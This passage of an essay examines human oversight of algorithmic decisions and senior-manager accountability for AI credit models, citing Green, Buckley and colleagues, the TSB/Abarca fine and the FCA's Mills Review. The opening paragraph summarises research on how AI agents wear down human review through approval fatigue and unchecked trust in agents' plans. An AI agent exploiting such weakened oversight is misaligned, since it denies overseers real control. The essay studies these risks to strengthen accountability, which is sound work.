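Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that current agents make this kind of review harder and wear down the people doing it. They describe "approval fatigue", in which users who get repeated permission requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. Experienced programmers also take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan says. Over time, reviewers may lose the skills needed to spot mistakes. The paper draws on earlier studies and has no experiment of its own, so it makes a good case that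 the danger exists but doesn't measure how large it is. Its proposed remedies include deliberate pauses in the agent's work, rotating reviewers, and regular practice at doing the task without AI.

### Institutional oversight

Green proposes institutional oversight, in which an agency has to justify an algorithm before using it for high-stakes decisions. He doesn't conclude that algorithms should run unsupervised, or that governments should stop using them.

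The agency would first write a report showing that the algorithm suits the decision. Green would ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by the police. For the rest, the answer depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only people decide; the algorithm has a role only where rigorous research shows a benefit | Only people decide |
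| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm decides | Mainly or only people decide; the algorithm has a role only where rigorous research shows a benefit |

If people and the algorithm are to work together, the agency would also have to show that the combination works. Green suggests laboratory tests, first with laypeople and then with the staff who would use the system, followed by monitoring once it is in use. Finally, the agency would publish its report and need approval from the public or an elected body before going ahead. One of his models is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

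Green's examples come from government, so placing consumer credit in the table requires judgment. He thinks algorithms may suit pure prediction problems, and predicting whether someone will repay an ordinary personal loan is close to one, which puts most consumer credit in the left-hand column. To count as trustworthy, a model must pass rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness, and its code, training data and development must be open to scrutiny. If its vendor keeps its workings secret, the phone-based model doesn't meet this standard and belongs at the top left, where the bank's staff should decide unless research shows that the model helps them. A well-tested and open credit model belongs at the bottom left, where Green would accept human supervision but warns that too much human involvement could make decisions worse. That warning counts against having an officer sign every refusal. Cases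 involving unusual circumstances, such as a recent illness, may require enough discretion to belong in the right-hand column.

A private bank could adopt the testing fairly easily, by running a trial of the model with its loan officers before buying it. Public approval is harder to transfer, because a bank has no equivalent of a city council. The nearest substitute is a financial supervisor, but here the two proposals conflict, because Buckley and his co-authors argue that supervisors cannot approve such models quickly enough to keep up with changes to them.

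### Can better design repair human oversight?

Some scholars accept much of Green's evidence and try to use it to design better oversight. Johann Laux, in a 2023 article on institutionalised distrust, assumes that overseers may lack competence or have bad incentives. For AI oversight, he borrows principles from democratic theory, where institutions are designed to work even if the people in them are fallible. Overseers would, for instance, have to justify their decisions. At a bank, that could mean a second person checks a sample of the loan officer's overrides and of the refusals the officer let stand.

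In 2024, Sarah Sterz and colleagues named four conditions an overseer must meet for oversight to be effective: enough power over the system and its effects, suitable access to relevant information, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. These conditions help explain the lending results. The officers in China could interview applicants and change the terms of a loan, so they had power and information. Chan's participants could have had the information, but their bonuses gave them a reason to avoid it.

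Green calls it an open question how far better design could improve oversight. He thinks it is promising to have people make their own judgment before they see the algorithm's, which helped in his experiment with Chen. But he gives several reasons to doubt that training and design can fully solve the problem. One is that organisations adopt algorithms because they predict better than people, then ask those same people to check the predictions, which is harder than making them. Another is that oversight policies are meant to provide both consistent rules and individual discretion, but don't specify which should prevail when they conflict. The field experiments weaken the first reason, at least for reviewers who have information the model lacks. They do less to address the second, because a bank still has to decide when an officer's view of an applicant should outweigh the score.

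Green's last doubt concerns systems that agencies should never adopt, such as those that expand surveillance. Even if reviewers corrected every inaccurate output, their success would make such a system harder to oppose, and it would still be difficult to hold the leaders who chose it to account.

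## Does making managers answerable escape the critique?

Green's evidence concerns people who judge individual outputs, so it has little direct bearing on a head of lending who never sees an application. To that extent, the proposal by Buckley and colleagues escapes his critique. But the head of lending will probably depend on case reviewers and on the vendor's explanations, and Green gives good reasons to distrust both. Personal liability also works only if regulators enforce it, and British regulators have seldom penalised individual managers.

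### What the two sides share

Green deliberately defines human oversight narrowly, separating it from institutional ways of governing algorithms, such as public task forces. In most of the studies he relies on, researchers observed how people responded to particular predictions. They did not test how managers decide whether to buy a model, how to check it or when to switch it off, so the studies don't show whether accountable managers succeed or fail.

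Both sides want leaders to answer for the systems they choose. Green cites the Austrian Public Employment Service, which uses an algorithm to help decide what support job seekers get. The agency praised the algorithm's objectivity and precision, but when the public objected, it described the output as only a "second opinion" for staff to review. Green argues that this lets leaders take credit when an algorithm works and blame staff when it doesn't. A bank's leaders would find that harder under a personal responsibility regime, because the regulator already holds a document naming the person in charge.

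Green also hopes that, under institutional oversight, people will respond to failures by asking whether the agency should have adopted the algorithm at all, instead of whether front-line staff checked it properly. A financial regulator could ask the head of lending much the same question.

### Explanations, approval and delegation

The two sides disagree more about explanations. Buckley and his co-authors rely on them to keep managers informed, but Green cites evidence that people can trust explanations that have no basis in how the algorithm works. In another study, people who could see a model's workings became worse at detecting its errors.

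Those participants were judging individual predictions, and explanations did help some reviewers in the lending field experiments. But a head of lending who reads a vendor's fluent account of a model could be misled in the same way. A statement that the score measures reliability might satisfy an executive without revealing that the model rejects people who observe a day of rest. Refusal rates for different kinds of applicant would be more useful. An explainability rule for managers should therefore require test results as well as a description.

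Buckley and colleagues reject prior licensing of AI, while Green demands prior approval, but their proposals are closer than this suggests. AI due diligence also takes place before a bank adopts a system, so the manager could write much of the report that Green asks for. Buckley and his co-authors would also accept rules that make firms report their use of AI and any resulting losses, and that let regulators restrict or ban particular applications. But their scheme doesn't require anyone outside the bank to approve a system beforehand.

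Their objection that models change too often for licensing is stronger against a regulator that approves each version of a model than against one that approves what the model is used for. A supervisor could decide once whether lenders may score people on their phone habits, and leave the lenders to manage weekly updates to their models.

Green's critique is most damaging when managers delegate. The head of lending could appoint trained loan officers, have them sign every refusal, and present this to the regulator as a reasonable step. If the officers can't reliably spot the model's mistakes, Green's loophole reappears at the manager's level, because a safeguard that doesn't work still protects the manager.

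The British duty to make sure that a delegate does the job partly answers the critique, and Green's evidence makes that duty more demanding. A manager who knows that reviewers often fail but never tests their own reviewers has a weak claim to have acted reasonably.

### When a careful manager's model does harm

The 2021 article rejects a manager's ignorance of how a black-box system works as a defence, but accepts due diligence as one. This leaves open who is accountable for harms that careful people fail to prevent.

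Suppose the head of lending tested the phone-based model thoroughly, corrected its treatment of rest days and checked refusals every month. A phone maker then changes its software so that older handsets stop recording some activity, and the model wrongly refuses 300 people before the bank notices and switches it off. The manager would face no penalty under a fault-based rule, because they did nothing wrong, but would be liable for the harm under strict liability, which applies however careful they were.

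Buckley and colleagues themselves point out that negligence is hard to prove when a system is opaque, which is part of the case for strict liability. A fault-based duty on managers eases the problem, since the regulator can examine test reports and minutes instead of the model's code. But the regulator must still show what a reasonable manager would have found, and the more opaque the model, the less that manager would have found. A manager who claims to have looked hard and seen nothing wrong is therefore still using a form of the black box defence.

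The most direct way to block this excuse is to treat the use of a model that nobody can adequately explain as a failure in itself. This approach depends mainly on the explainability requirement, so if regulators waived that requirement for some uses, as the authors suggest they might, managers could use the excuse again.

Strict liability makes more sense for the bank than for the manager. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model earns the bank £300,000 a year but causes customers £500,000 of harm, even after every reasonable precaution. A bank liable only for carelessness would keep the model because its customers bear the loss, but a bank liable for all the harm would drop it because it would lose £200,000 a year. Disqualifying a manager who took every reasonable precaution would add little to that incentive and would make the job less attractive to the thoughtful people Buckley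 and his co-authors want to keep.

Fear of a penalty may also lead people to hide mistakes. Buckley and his co-authors mention "blame-free remediation", in which firms learn from failures without punishing anyone, as a possible part of regulation adapted to AI. They don't explain how it would work alongside the threat of disqualification. A regulator could perhaps protect managers who report a fault promptly and penalize only those who ignore or conceal one.

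Their proposal is therefore best read as a fault-based duty on the manager, which needs a separate rule to compensate the 300 applicants. The article doesn't supply that rule because it covers regulatory tools and deliberately leaves out liability under private law.

### What a manager watching the totals can see

In the earlier example, reviewers overrode 600 of a model's 10,000 decisions and raised the number of errors from 500 to 700. A head of lending would easily see the 600 overrides, but the extra errors are harder to see because the bank has to know which decisions were right. If a reviewer approves someone the model would have refused, the bank eventually learns from the borrower's repayments whether the reviewer was right. It can't learn this when a reviewer refuses someone the model would have approved, because it never lends the money.

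The manager can solve this problem with a trial in which the bank lends to a random sample of the applicants whom reviewers want to refuse against the model's advice, and records who repays. The results, combined with the repayment records of people whom reviewers approved, would show that about two thirds of the overrides were wrong. The manager might then allow overrides only where an officer has information that the model lacks. If reviewers made 150 overrides under the new rule and got 120 of them right, errors would fall to 410.

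A reviewer working through one case at a time could not have discovered any of this. Green also wants agencies to keep collecting data on overrides after they adopt an algorithm, for instance to check for racial disparities. Somebody has to commission that work and act on it, and a manager whose career is at stake is a reasonable choice.

An overall refusal rate can hide errors that affect a small group. Suppose 40 of the 10,000 applicants put their phones away one day a week for religious reasons, and the model wrongly refuses 20 of them. That is 0.2% of all applications, too few to change the overall rate noticeably. The bank probably doesn't record its customers' religion, so it can't compare refusal rates between religious groups. It could compare people with a weekly gap in their phone use with others on similar incomes, but only if someone thinks to do so.

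If the model rejects an applicant because the bank confused their records with someone else's, the error may not be part of any pattern. Only a complaint, or a reviewer who opens the file, will help that person. A manager who cut errors from 700 to 410 would have done well by most regulators' standards, but 410 people would still have received the wrong decision. A manager's responsibility for the system can't replace an applicant's right to have someone look at their case again.

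### The enforcement record

The closest British technology case involves no AI. In April 2018, the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, and online, telephone and branch services failed almost immediately. The failures affected all 550 branches, and some problems lasted for months. Almost five years later, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' soundness, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) set the penalty at £116,600 and reduced it to £81,620 because Abarca settled early.

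Abarca was the named senior manager for TSB's relationship with SABIS, the sister company that built and ran the platform. Two weeks before the move, SABIS sent a letter saying it was confident that the platform was ready. The letter referred to assurances from SABIS's own suppliers, some of which SABIS had not yet received. The PRA found that the assurances were partly statements of good intention, and that Abarca relied on them without checking whether SABIS had examined them critically. Abarca told colleagues that the bank could depend on SABIS's confirmation, but the board never received the letter. Abarca also failed to have SABIS's abilities formally reassessed after earlier, smaller launches had problems.

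This is good evidence for part of Buckley's argument. The regulator rejected reliance on a supplier's word, and the head of lending would be relying on just that by accepting a vendor's assurances about the phone-based model. The regulator also built its case from a letter, an attestation and the board's papers, without having to show that Abarca could have predicted the faults in configuration, capacity and coding. A regulator could investigate a manager's handling of an opaque model in the same way.

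The PRA applied a fault test. It held Abarca liable because Abarca's conduct fell "outside the range of reasonable responses" for someone in that job, not merely because the platform failed. The law firm Macfarlanes, in *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime*, noted that these findings concerned Abarca's own conduct. The findings left open whether a senior manager could be liable for misconduct by subordinates, which would matter to a head of lending whose loan officers made bad overrides.

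TSB's failure was also obvious, because customers could not reach their accounts and newspapers reported it. A credit model that rejects a few hundred creditworthy borrowers may never prompt an investigation, however good the bank's records are.

O'Connor's commentary on the fine calls it a "relatively rare example" of action against an individual under the regime. In April 2022, according to Macfarlanes, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers, had 47 open investigations into senior managers. That count is old, and an investigation may not lead to a penalty. Penalties could be few because managers have become careful or because they have little to fear, and the figures don't show which. Abarca was also fined rather than disqualified, and Buckley and his co-authors think managers fear disqualification most.

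Australia's Financial Accountability Regime, which has covered banks since March 2024, is too new to settle the question. If Australian cases take as long as Abarca's did, the first failures under the regime may not lead to published penalties until 2029 or later.

### What regulators now expect

Officials at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, have taken a position close to Buckley's. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* reports that the officials consider human checks on individual outputs an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI. They want firms to assign responsibility for the integrity of the whole process. By "human in the loop" they mean the person who reviews individual cases, and their doubts about that person resemble Green's.

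The FCA has ruled out new regulations for AI and will rely on existing ones, including the senior managers regime, according to the trade publication FOW (2026). The FCA's board asked executive director Sheldon Mills to study how AI might change retail finance by 2030. His review came after MPs had criticised regulators, according to Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review* (2026).

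Mills (2026), in *The Mills Review*, concluded that the regulatory framework "remains sound" and reported that no firm had argued for changing the accountability model. The firms' position is weaker support for the model than it seems, because they may prefer a regime they know to a new one and may also find the present one fairly comfortable.

Mills expects people's role to shift from using AI as a tool towards watching it act within agreed limits. The law firm TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* says that the senior managers regime works well while AI assists people or makes recommendations. Opacity becomes a problem as people delegate more to AI. Mills adds that accountability gets harder to trace when models change over time and firms depend on outside providers. Buckley and his co-authors designed their proposal for these conditions, which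 put the regime they rely on under the most strain.

Mills also wants the FCA to use AI to look for risks across the financial system, such as many lenders relying on the same model and making the same mistake. As with colluding algorithms, no manager can see that from inside one bank.

The most pressing uncertainty for managers is how much care counts as taking reasonable steps. In *FCA Mills Review early indications for AI development in financial services*, another law firm, CMS, reads the FCA as holding that complexity is not a valid defence. But in a later note, *The Mills Review*, CMS describes how the reasonable steps duty applies as an open question.

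In October 2026 the FCA published *AI in financial services*, which gives examples of good and poor practice drawn from its supervision, its contact with industry and its testing schemes. The FCA warned of a risk of "overreliance" on AI providers, O'Hanlon reports in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (2026). Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* says lawyers expect the FCA to act on failings it detected at more than 200 firms. But David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, complained in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the findings shed "little light on regulatory expectations".

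The complaint has force, because a fault-based regime can only guide managers who know roughly what counts as fault. Managers could complete a long checklist without learning much about their models. Regulators could instead name a few things that will normally count as failures. After the Abarca case, an obvious one would be accepting a vendor's claims without testing them. Another would be relying on case reviewers whom nobody has tested.

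Even a clear standard may not give managers enough power over their suppliers. The FCA spoke to around 140 firms in 2025 and reported that they found it a "challenge" to judge whether suppliers' use of AI fitted the firms' own risk frameworks, according to MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026). British banks had by then been under the senior managers regime for nine years. Liability gives a manager a reason to press a vendor for answers, but a large vendor with many other customers can still refuse.

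### Using the model outside finance

Buckley and colleagues claim that their approach suits other regulated industries, but it depends on arrangements that finance already has. Firms need a licence to operate, the law or the regulator identifies the roles that carry responsibility, and the regulator can remove people from those roles. Hong Kong, for example, requires securities firms to name a manager in charge of each core function, including IT.

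Even finance doesn't have these arrangements everywhere. When Buckley and his co-authors wrote, the US Federal Reserve had proposed something similar for the most important institutions but had not adopted it. Other regulated industries may have only some of these arrangements. A hospital may need a licence and its doctors may need to register, but the executive who buys a diagnostic system holds no professional status that a regulator could take away. The law would have to create such a status before a regulator could threaten to remove it.

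Technology suppliers are a harder case. The vendor of the phone-based model doesn't lend money, so a financial regulator generally can't disqualify its chief executive. Buckley and his co-authors mention that sanctions might extend to unregulated technology companies, but they don't develop the idea. Britain has a separate regime for suppliers critical to the financial sector, which can cover major cloud providers but probably not a small credit-scoring company.

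Sometimes there is no regulated firm between the consumer and the AI. Mills found that about 26% of consumers trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, although few realise that the formal routes to redress won't apply. If a chatbot steers someone towards an unsuitable loan, the regulator may have no manager to hold accountable. Mills recommends reviewing which activities the FCA regulates, but the Treasury decides that, not the FCA.

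Many government agencies lack the same foundations. A welfare office doesn't need a licence to assess claims, and its head usually answers to a minister or an elected body instead of an independent regulator. A government could name an official as responsible for each algorithm, which would at least make it harder to blame front-line staff. But the leaders who wanted the algorithm would often be the ones who could remove that official. Green's requirement for public approval suits these agencies better, because it gives people outside the agency a chance to reject the algorithm.
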